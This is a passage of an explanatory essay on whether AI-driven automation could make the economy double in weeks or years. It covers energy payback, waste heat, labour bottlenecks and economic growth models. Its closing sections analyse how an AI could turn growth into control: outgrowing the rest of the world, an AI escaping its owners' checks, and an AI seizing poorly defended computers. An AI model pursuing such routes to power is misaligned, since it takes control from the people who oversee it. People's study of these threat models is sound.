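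The payback figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. Binder estimates that building a pot for smelting aluminium takes 2,630 gigajoules, and that making the aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62,000 gigajoules, so building the pot uses as much energy as 16 days of production. That hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, but if output doubles every two weeks, the average pot is only about three weeks old and has had little time to produce aluminium. For the whole system, the growth rate *g* per day satisfies 10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1, where the second term covers the factories. The solution is about 0.054, so the power supply doubles in 13 days. Construction and processing delays lengthen that to 16 days.

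Binder repeats the calculation with and without batteries and long power lines, and adds up to twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the system with batteries and long lines would double in 32 days with no supply delays.

Engineers would have to solve several problems first. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and Binder's proposal needs about 25 per cent from a thin film in ordinary weather. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy supply, but seawater contains plenty of iodine, and a different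 perovskite might not need caesium. Copper would run short only after panels covered most of the world's land.

### Chips, robots and vehicles

Even if all of this worked, the whole economy might still be unable to double in weeks. Energy payback sets only an upper limit on growth, and the slowest essential industry might grow far more slowly than that. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains and very precise manufacturing and are much harder to analyse from basic physics.

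A silicon wafer for the most advanced chips now spends about 90 days in the factory. If the power supply doubled every 16 days, it would be nearly fifty times larger by the time the wafer came out. Binder assumes that AI could cut the 90 days to about 30, during which the power supply would still grow almost fourfold. Chipmakers could allow for this by starting far more wafers than they currently needed, but they would first need enough factories to process them.

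### Flies, rats and learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar look to biology to estimate the maximum speed of growth. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a good guide to machines that must build other complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can grow from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days. Rats, the more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

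These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they have help that an industrial economy wouldn't. Laboratory flies eat sugar and yeast that people supply, whereas robots would have to mine, refine and shape their own materials. Algae are a fairer comparison because they grow from light, water and simple chemicals. Binder notes that the fastest double every couple of hours, but algae can't generate electricity or hold up a bridge. Machines might still be able to copy themselves faster than any organism, since evolution did not try every possible design.

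Very small machines might come closest to biological speeds. Davidson and Hadshar expect the last stage of an industrial explosion to be nanotechnology, in which machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small objects have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in material faster relative to their size. But Binder points out that a nanotechnological economy would still need batteries and power lines if it used energy at night or far from where it was collected, which would keep its doubling time at weeks. If it used all its energy when and where it was collected, he can't rule out doubling in several days. Both estimates concern technology that nobody has, so they are more useful as upper limits on growth than as forecasts.

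Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how quickly growth could accelerate. As an industry makes more of something, it usually learns to make it more cheaply. They cite studies in which costs halve after one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, and after about three in the economy as a whole. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

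They then extend the trend to the largest number of robots that Earth could power. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion, a billion times as many, if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. If the doubling time starts at one year, they calculate that it would fall to a few days at the slowest rate of learning, a few hours at the middle rate and less than a second at the fastest.

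That last figure is about a thirtieth of a second. Light takes longer than that to travel a distance equal to Earth's diameter, so the number of robots would double before an order could reach factories on the other side of the world. The extrapolation fails because learning curves describe costs, and cheaper parts still take time to make and move. By the delay formula for an automated economy, even a one-day delay between making a part and using it would keep the doubling time above an hour.

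The slower versions have problems too. Humanoid robots are new, but their motors, batteries and chips are not, so manufacturers have already used up much of the early learning. Thirty doublings would also extend the trend far beyond past experience. Thermodynamics limits how far the energy needed to make materials can fall, which leaves room for only a threefold improvement in Binder's solar system. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. Doubling in days is at least consistent with what biology can do, but little except arithmetic supports doubling in hours or less.

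### When waste heat becomes a problem

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when that heat would boil the oceans. Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year, while people use 633 exajoules. The heat a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to warm Earth from *T*₀ to *T*, people would have to release (*T*/*T*₀)⁴ − 1 times as much heat as it absorbs from sunlight. Nachtrieb and Smith find that reaching boiling point requires a roughly 22,000-fold increase in energy use, which would take 67 years at 15 per cent growth a year.

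Their result implies a starting temperature of about −18 °C, which is Earth's temperature as seen from space. Starting from the average surface temperature of about 15 °C brings the date forward by only five years. The growth rate they assume matters more, because they apply the recent 15 per cent annual growth in data-centre electricity to all human energy use. If only data centres grew that fast, from about 500 terawatt-hours today, the limit would be reached about four decades later.

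*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the calculation, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached boiling point. The next table uses the same formula, starting from 15 °C, and assumes that all the extra energy comes from nuclear power or another source that adds its full heat to the planet.

| Doublings of energy use | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Direct warming | Time at one doubling every eight months |
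|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 °C | 2 years |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.7 °C | 4 years |
| 9 | 6% | 6 °C | 6 years |
| 11 | 24% | 22 °C | 7 years and 4 months |
| 13 | 95% | 69 °C | 8 years and 8 months |

The real warming would probably be greater, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. So the comfortable limit is probably six or seven doublings rather than 13. The economy could still use around a hundred times as much energy as it does today. If it burned fossil fuels instead, carbon dioxide would become a serious problem much sooner.

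*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) analyses planets whose energy use keeps growing exponentially and concludes that the waste heat would eventually make them lose their liquid water. Solar power reduces waste heat but doesn't eliminate it, because solar panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected (Discover Magazine, *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*).

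How much heat solar panels add depends on where they are. Suppose a panel receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight, absorbs 95 per cent of it and delivers 40 watts of electricity. If it covers dark forest that used to absorb 90 per cent, the planet gains 10 watts of heat, a quarter of the electricity delivered. If it covers pale desert that used to absorb 65 per cent, the planet gains 60 watts, more than the electricity delivered. Builders could offset some of this heat by making other surfaces more reflective.

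### Whether thermodynamics stops growth early

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and Earth's capacity to absorb heat. A sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), gives a countdown of 6.5 years. It predicts that AI will make the economy more efficient but that firms will use the savings to expand, so total heat will still rise.

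Expansion could well cancel the savings, but the countdown is hard to reconcile with the planet's heat balance. If data centres doubled their electricity use every year for 6.5 years, they would use about 90 times as much as now. That is around a quarter of humanity's present energy supply, and it would directly warm the planet by about three thousandths of a degree. Local grids and rivers would reach their limits long before the planet as a whole did.

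Herrmann-Pillath (2025) argues more generally, in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, that the heat from computing rules out explosive growth. He says that real computers can't reach the theoretical minimum energy for erasing information, and that language models are especially wasteful. But he gives no figures, and the available ones don't support his conclusion. At Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, today's inefficient servers could match all of humanity's paid thinking with less than 2 per cent of the world's energy supply.

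Erdil and Besiroglu reach the opposite conclusion. They judge it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent explosive growth, which they define as growth of at least 30 per cent a year. They estimate that Earth could support 10⁴⁰ computing operations a year, enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or about ten million times the present population. Even if each worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, they see room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold expansion. They call it unlikely, rather than very unlikely, that shortages of land, energy and equipment would block explosive growth.

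Much of the disagreement is about how long growth could last. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that energy use growing at its historical pace would bring Earth to boiling point in a little over 400 years. According to UC San Diego Today, he meant this to show that such growth can't continue indefinitely, not as a prediction. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. That is enough time for 13 doublings at one every two years, so his limit would end an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Growth of 30 per cent a year could continue for about 17 years before waste heat warmed the planet by a degree.

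That limit also holds only if somebody chooses to respect it. People would want to stop expanding while the planet was still comfortable, but machines could keep working in heat that killed crops, as long as they could keep their chips cool. Nachtrieb and Smith suggest moving energy collection into space, where waste heat need not reach Earth. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from such a move, but the physics is sound. An economy that reached Earth's heat limit could keep growing if it could build and launch equipment fast enough.

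## Work that cannot be automated or sped up

Doubling times of a year or less assume that machines do every job production needs. If people still have to do some of those jobs, the supply of workers limits output again. How tight the limit is depends on how much human work remains and whether people who lose other jobs can do it. The limit lasts until machines can do the remaining jobs.

### The 1/f formula

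Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of work. A fraction *f* of that work can't be automated or sped up, and machines do the rest *s* times as efficiently as before. The work per unit of output falls to *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*, so the same resources produce 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times as much. However large *s* becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/*f*. With *f* = 0.05, machines ten times as efficient raise output 6.9-fold, machines a hundred times as efficient raise it 16.8-fold, and no machines can raise it more than 20-fold. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers apply to programs in which some steps can't run faster.

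Critics of explosive growth conclude from this result that once output has risen 20-fold, the economy can grow only as fast as its workers multiply or improve. Binder emphasises how much growth is possible before that limit. If people must still handle one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers will probably have automated the last tasks. A 20-fold increase, which is a little over four doublings, would take about 98 years at the 3.1 per cent annual growth that the IMF expects for 2026, or just over four years if output doubled every year.

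The formula also assumes that displaced workers take up the work that remains. If machines replace 95 of every 100 workers and the other five carry on as before, output doesn't rise, because those five still do the same amount of essential work. The 20-fold gain comes from moving the 95 displaced workers into the remaining jobs. They could learn warehouse work in weeks, but an electrician needs years of training, so an economy might approach the ceiling slowly.

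### Why scarce work takes a growing share of spending

Suppose a product needs $95 of work that machines can take over and $5 of work that only people can do. If machines make the first part a hundred times cheaper, the product costs $5.95, and human work makes up 84 per cent of the cost instead of 5. Making the machines' part free would then save only another 95 cents. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), suggesting that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

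Computers have followed this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that the number of transistors he carries in his pocket has grown 100-million-fold since the early 1970s. Yet computing's share of American income has been only about 3 to 4.5 per cent since 1985, because prices fell almost as fast as quantities rose. Jones gives a similar example from medicine. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

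### A model fitted to past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the American economy. Output is *Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks can't substitute for each other at all, just as extra engines can't make up for missing car bodies. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even if the amounts of all the others are unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

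If machines did unlimited amounts of tasks that now account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited software would add just under 1 per cent. Unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, estimated at a third of output, would add only 18 per cent.

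These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model to calculate the gain with and without moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks. If people still do a fraction *f* of tasks, moving everyone into them multiplies the gain by exactly 1/*f*. With *f* = 0.05 and σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if displaced workers stay idle and 72-fold if they all move. The second figure is above 1/*f*, which is 20, because at σ = 0.3 producers can use a lot of cheap machine work to save a little human work.

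Jones and Tonetti's 5 per cent is also a larger share of today's work than Binder's one task in 20, because their list includes tasks that machines took over long ago. They estimate that machines did 81 per cent of all tasks in 2023 and people did 19 per cent. If 5 per cent of all tasks can never be automated, that is about a quarter of what people do now. If *f* is a quarter, the simple ceiling is fourfold.

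To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. They conclude that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks. They also find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. But if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

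They then run the model forwards, with automation and research speeding each other up. If the historical pattern continues, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In a second version, machines of every kind improve as fast as computers have. Growth then approaches 10 per cent by 2040 in their March draft, and 13 per cent in slides that Jones presented in May. Income becomes infinite around 2060, which presumably means the model has stopped applying. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which workers themselves improve.

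### When growth explodes

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that growth rises sharply once machines can substitute closely enough for workers. In the simplest case, *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the stock of machines, *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, *L* is the number of workers and *B* is each worker's output. Output can then grow about as fast as machines can copy themselves. If *A* also rises, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

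An industrial explosion could happen without machines replacing people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can build more machines without human labour, their number can grow rapidly while restaurants and nurseries still need staff. People's consumption might then rise slowly even as factories multiplied. This supports Binder's view that automating babysitters or lawyers is irrelevant to industrial growth. A human bottleneck could stop an industrial explosion only if it were in mining, construction, manufacturing or the work of directing them.

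They also show why a scarce resource need not put a hard limit on growth. Suppose land earns 5 per cent of income, producers can partly replace it with other inputs, and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. In their formula, long-run growth is the rate of technological improvement divided by the income share of inputs that can't be multiplied. Today that share is about two-thirds, mostly labour, so growth is 1.5 per cent a year. After full automation, land is the only such input, so growth is 20 per cent a year.

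Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research instead of production in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, discoveries in one field speed up work in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of work elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

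Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their views on bottlenecks. But growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines eventually do every task. The forecasts differ in how soon that happens. In the first version of the model, the share of tasks left to people initially shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year, which would halve it in 41 years. In the faster version, it shrinks by 4 per cent a year, which would halve it in 17.

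Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, from the optimists' side, that σ no longer matters once human labour isn't the weak link. The blogger expects robots to match typical workers around 2030 and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The post argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to reflect much of what AI can now do. It also relies on a graph by the evaluator METR of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. However, these are largely software tasks, and there is much less evidence for the blogger's claim that the trend extends to physical work.

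### Robots

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to Binder, and language models can steer robot arms and fly drones. Jones and Tonetti give much harder examples of work that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

Binder thinks the machinery is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So even crude hands can do skilled work when they are controlled well. Bayesian Investor disagrees, and thinks the control software can already learn about as well as people can and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. Neither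 describes a problem that engineers could never solve, but solving it could take a long time. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after several finished a desert race run by the US military's research agency in 2005.

Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell a full-size one for $20,000, but fewer than 100,000 humanoids have been made so far. If half of the world's workers do manual jobs and each robot can do the work of four people, replacing those workers would take about 450 million robots, or 12 doublings of the total made to date. At one doubling every two years, as with solar panels and smartphones when demand was strong, that would take 24 years. At the pace of wartime synthetic rubber production, it would take five and a half. These delays don't cap growth permanently unless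 making machines requires some job that robots can never do.

### Advanced chips

The installed stock of AI chips could do about a tenth of humanity's paid work, on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never adds more than nine times the present amount of labour, output can rise at most tenfold, even with every job automated. By the same reasoning, today's chips would add about 10 per cent to output.

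According to an industry forecast, capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by only 14 per cent a year. Software improvements could partly make up for this slow growth. Li estimates that the number of AI agents each unit of computing power could support rose about 1.8-fold within a year. If that continued, 14 per cent more chips a year would still double the number of agents annually, even without better chip designs. That rate of improvement can't continue for ever, but nobody knows when it will end.

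The price of chips looks like less of a problem than the time it takes to expand production. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth passes 30 per cent a year if the equipment that replaces a worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* here is the share of output that the economy invests. If that share is 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. At Binder's prices, the equipment costs about $11,000, made up of $3,300 of data centre and a quarter of a $30,000 robot. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the equipment would cost about $40,000, and the economy would have to invest 40 per cent of its output to reach the same growth rate.

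Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about an 80 per cent chance that using AI to make more chips could by itself sustain accelerating AI progress, and about a 50 per cent chance that using AI to improve software could. Both estimates are judgements about AI progress rather than total output. The supply of chips seems likely to slow growth for several years while companies build new plants. It would limit the growth rate for longer only if extra money and AI engineers couldn't speed up construction.

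### Experiments and clinical trials

Suppose a new drug takes four years of design and paperwork and six years of trials in patients. An AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would shorten the wait from ten years to six, making development about 1.7 times as fast. But a company with enough patients and clinics could test a hundred drugs at once. The number of new drugs each year could then rise a hundredfold, even though each one still took six years. Slow trials delay the first results by a fixed time. They limit the rate of progress only if there aren't enough patients, or if each trial has to wait for the results of the one before.

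Trammell and Korinek draw a similar distinction for research in general. Automating it might speed up growth greatly if researchers can work in parallel, but growth might stay bounded if they can't. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if *r* + *d* is greater than 1. *r* measures how much extra research raises productivity, which they put at 0.32 from American data. *d* measures how much output rises when every input that people can build, including AI workers, is multiplied. Growth would therefore accelerate if *d* were above 0.68, which means that doubling all those inputs would need to raise output by only about 60 per cent.

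Binder's one-year doubling time relies only on known methods, so slow experiments hinder a plan that needs a new drug or weapon much more than a plan that needs more steel.

### Checking by people

In mathematics and computer science, AI can already produce work faster than people can check it. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), its staff called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one day, which a single submitter would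 need about 30 years to post under the limit.

Under the 1/*f* formula, total output can't rise more than 20-fold if a person has to spend three minutes checking what once took an hour to write. A computer can check a formal proof without help, but nobody has an equivalent test for a legal contract or a bridge design. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a world in which AI is so unreliable that people keep a quarter of all tasks. With a low elasticity of one-third, output still rises eightfold if displaced workers move into checking, but it only doubles if they don't.

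Human checking limits output for as long as people require it. They may relax this requirement as AI systems build a record of good work, or because a competitor has stopped checking. An AI system that escaped its owners' control wouldn't have to follow it.

### Law and public refusal

Governments can stop an AI system quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Keeping a valuable technology out of use everywhere is much harder. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England barred skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers still took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s,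 and the government eventually repealed the bans.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to work about as well as controls on nuclear weapons, which have slowed their spread without stopping it. Large data centres are easy to find, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, their makers would build in a neighbouring one, and he expects the same between countries. Short of a lasting worldwide ban, laws would delay growth and change where it happened, but not cap output.

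People might also refuse to buy what machines make. Fans still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and many patients may want a human therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on human labour for 5 to 10 per cent of today's tasks. At an elasticity of 0.7, which they consider realistic, output could still rise more than a thousandfold. That figure, too, assumes that displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. These preferences limit what can be sold to consumers, but they hardly affect how fast a steel mill can supply a robot factory.

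### Nine objections and their ratings

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, meaning at least 30 per cent a year.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation stops AI's development or use | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads too slowly from task to task | 10–33% |
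| AI systems are too hard to control or trust | 10–33% |
| Official statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research becomes too difficult | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth, so AI won't | 1–10% |
| Physical limits stop growth early | 1–10% |

They reached the second rating partly by looking at history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. Based on that record alone, they would estimate a 40 per cent chance of another bottleneck before the next tenfold speed-up. They lowered the estimate partly because existing evidence suggests that *d*, the response of output to extra inputs, is well above the 0.68 that accelerating growth requires. They also expect that a rapidly growing AI workforce could produce explosive growth for a while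 even if the objection were correct. On equipment, they note that China's economy has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and about 15 per cent at its fastest, so explosive growth would need only twice that top rate. On slow automation, they think full automation would plausibly come at most 30 to 40 years after AI first noticeably affects growth.

Each objection has a small chance of holding, but if they were independent and each chance were near the middle of its range, the probability that none held would be about 27 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, because an AI capable enough to get round one bottleneck could probably get round others. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33 to 66 per cent.

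### Growth figures in 2026

So far the economy is growing at an ordinary pace. The IMF's forecast of 3.1 per cent world growth in 2026 is about a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth, and world unemployment is only 4.9 per cent. Jones says in his slides from May that American income per person is still growing by 2 per cent a year, as it has since about 1880. The faster version of his model with Tonetti starts with growth of 4.7 per cent, so it doesn't describe the present economy.

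Economic growth probably hasn't been much faster than official figures show. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. They also report that rich countries tend to revise their official growth figures up about as often as down.

A modest effect from AI would be hard to see in one year's figures. Jones and Tonetti cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They also cite an estimate of 0.7 points by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data. Binder objects that forecasts as low as Acemoglu's amount to assuming that AI won't improve on its 2023 abilities for ten years.

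Growth can also be slow now and become explosive later. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the great majority of weak links. Suppose a country automates 5 per cent of its original work each year, machines do that work for almost nothing, and the people they displace move into the remaining work. Output is then proportional to 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of the original work that people still do. Output grows by 5 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the tenth. In the nineteenth year, *f* falls from 10 to 5 per cent and output doubles.

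Even the first year of that example would have added more to growth than all sources combined did in the world economy in 2026. Either machines took over much less than 5 per cent of the world's work this year, or the people they replaced have not yet found other productive work. The low unemployment rate makes the first explanation more likely.

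## From producing more to taking power

Even explosive growth wouldn't by itself give AI systems control. If everyone's factories multiply at the same rate, each owner keeps the same share of a larger total. To take control by producing more, an AI would need headroom that it could use and its opponents couldn't. Otherwise, it would need a route to power that didn't depend on production.

### How a small sector could overtake the rest

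If an AI controls 1 per cent of world industry and the other 99 per cent never grows, the AI's sector has to become 99 times as large to match the rest, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year, or 2.2 years at one every four months, which is the fast end of Binder's central estimate for an economy free to change its production methods.

More generally, a sector with a share *s* of world industry overtakes the rest after ln((1 − *s*)/*s*)/(*g* − *h*) years, where *g* is the sector's growth rate and *h* is everyone else's. The table applies this to a sector that starts with 1 per cent.

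| Growth in the rest of the world | Sector doubles every year | Sector doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.1 per cent a year | 6.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Doubles every two years | 13.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Doubles every year | Never | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every four months | Never | Never |

If the rest of the world automates equally well, the sector stays at 1 per cent. The starting share matters less than the difference in growth rates. A sector that began with 0.01 per cent would need about twice as long to overtake a static world as one that began with 1 per cent.

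Physical limits wouldn't prevent this growth. If the sector grew 99-fold while the rest of the world's output stayed the same, world industry would only double, and doubling energy use once would hardly warm the planet. But better management alone would not be enough. A one-off 2.7-fold gain, the cautious estimate for today's workplaces, would let a group overtake the rest of the world only if the group already had 27 per cent of world industry and the rest didn't grow. Even with a tenfold gain, the group would need to start with 9 per cent.

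An AI preparing for war might not have to match everyone else's total output. Suppose its sector put 40 per cent of production into weapons, as American manufacturers did in 1944, while everyone else put in 2 per cent. The sector would match their weapons production once it was a twentieth of their size, which would take 2.3 doublings from a start of 1 per cent. But its opponents could convert their factories too, and they would have twenty times as much industry to convert.

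### What a head start is worth

Competitors rarely automate at the same moment. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and the leader keeps that advantage if everyone then grows at the same rate. A fourfold advantage would raise a sector from 1 per cent of world industry to only about 4 per cent. But a country that began with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would reach half once its output had tripled relative to everyone else's, which would take a head start of 1.6 years.

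A lead can also widen without any further advantage if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose one country produces 50 per cent more than another and both grow by 3 per cent a year. The smaller one is about 14 years behind. If both later follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years behind, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much.

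That example treats the two countries as closed economies. When countries trade, each one's growth also depends on what its partners can make. If the other three-quarters of the world economy traded freely with each other and shut out the leader, they would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest of the world without falling behind. The United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States might reach it alone if AI produced a rise like Britain's between 1500 and 1900, when Britain's share of world output grew from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. But most of that period came before the factory age, so it is weak evidence about an AI lead that lasts a few years.

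Giving up trade would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips on its own. If the break cut everyone's output by two-thirds, a leader whose economy doubled every year would recover in about 1.6 years and could then keep widening its lead. Few elected governments would choose this, but a government that cared mainly about dominance might.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Rivals can buy a new robot and take it apart, or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's AI. The leader's companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. A German manufacturer that designed robots with American AI would build them in Germany, where the German government could tax the proceeds. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

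Copying helps rivals catch up only if they can copy as fast as the leader invents. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times as fast as today, a lag of six months would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. Human engineers would still be working out how to copy a machine long after the leader had replaced it. Rivals with AI almost as good as the leader's could copy much faster. It therefore seems possible for one country to outgrow the rest, but probably only if its AI is well ahead and its government works hard to stop the technology from spreading abroad.

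If an alliance of countries with 51 per cent of world output left the other 49 per cent behind, members with 26 per cent could later follow that precedent and leave behind the members with the remaining 25 per cent. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. The risk is smaller for a single government that can stop parts of its economy from breaking away, and for an AI whose copies all share the same goals.

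This would be much harder for a company than for a country. The world's productive buildings and equipment are worth roughly $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of them and had nine months before competitors caught up with its AI, it would have to double its holdings every month to match that. If its holdings doubled every four months, it would have less than $5 trillion after nine months.

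### Hanson and Yudkowsky on keeping a lead

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could keep its discoveries to itself long enough to outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It shares almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked why anyone who would doubt UberTool's business plan should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

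Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team had as much of a head start in tools that improve tools as any group ever had, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

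Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor can get ahead of the others. Information leaks, shared standards and dependence on outside suppliers keep competitors close together. A competitor can pull away if it claims a valuable resource first, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

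Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. A mouse made Engelbart's engineers somewhat faster at their work, but it didn't make them cleverer. An AI that improved its own design would be cleverer when it started on the next improvement. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

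So far the leading AI companies have behaved more as Hanson expected. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. Their secrets also leak. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He said they had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

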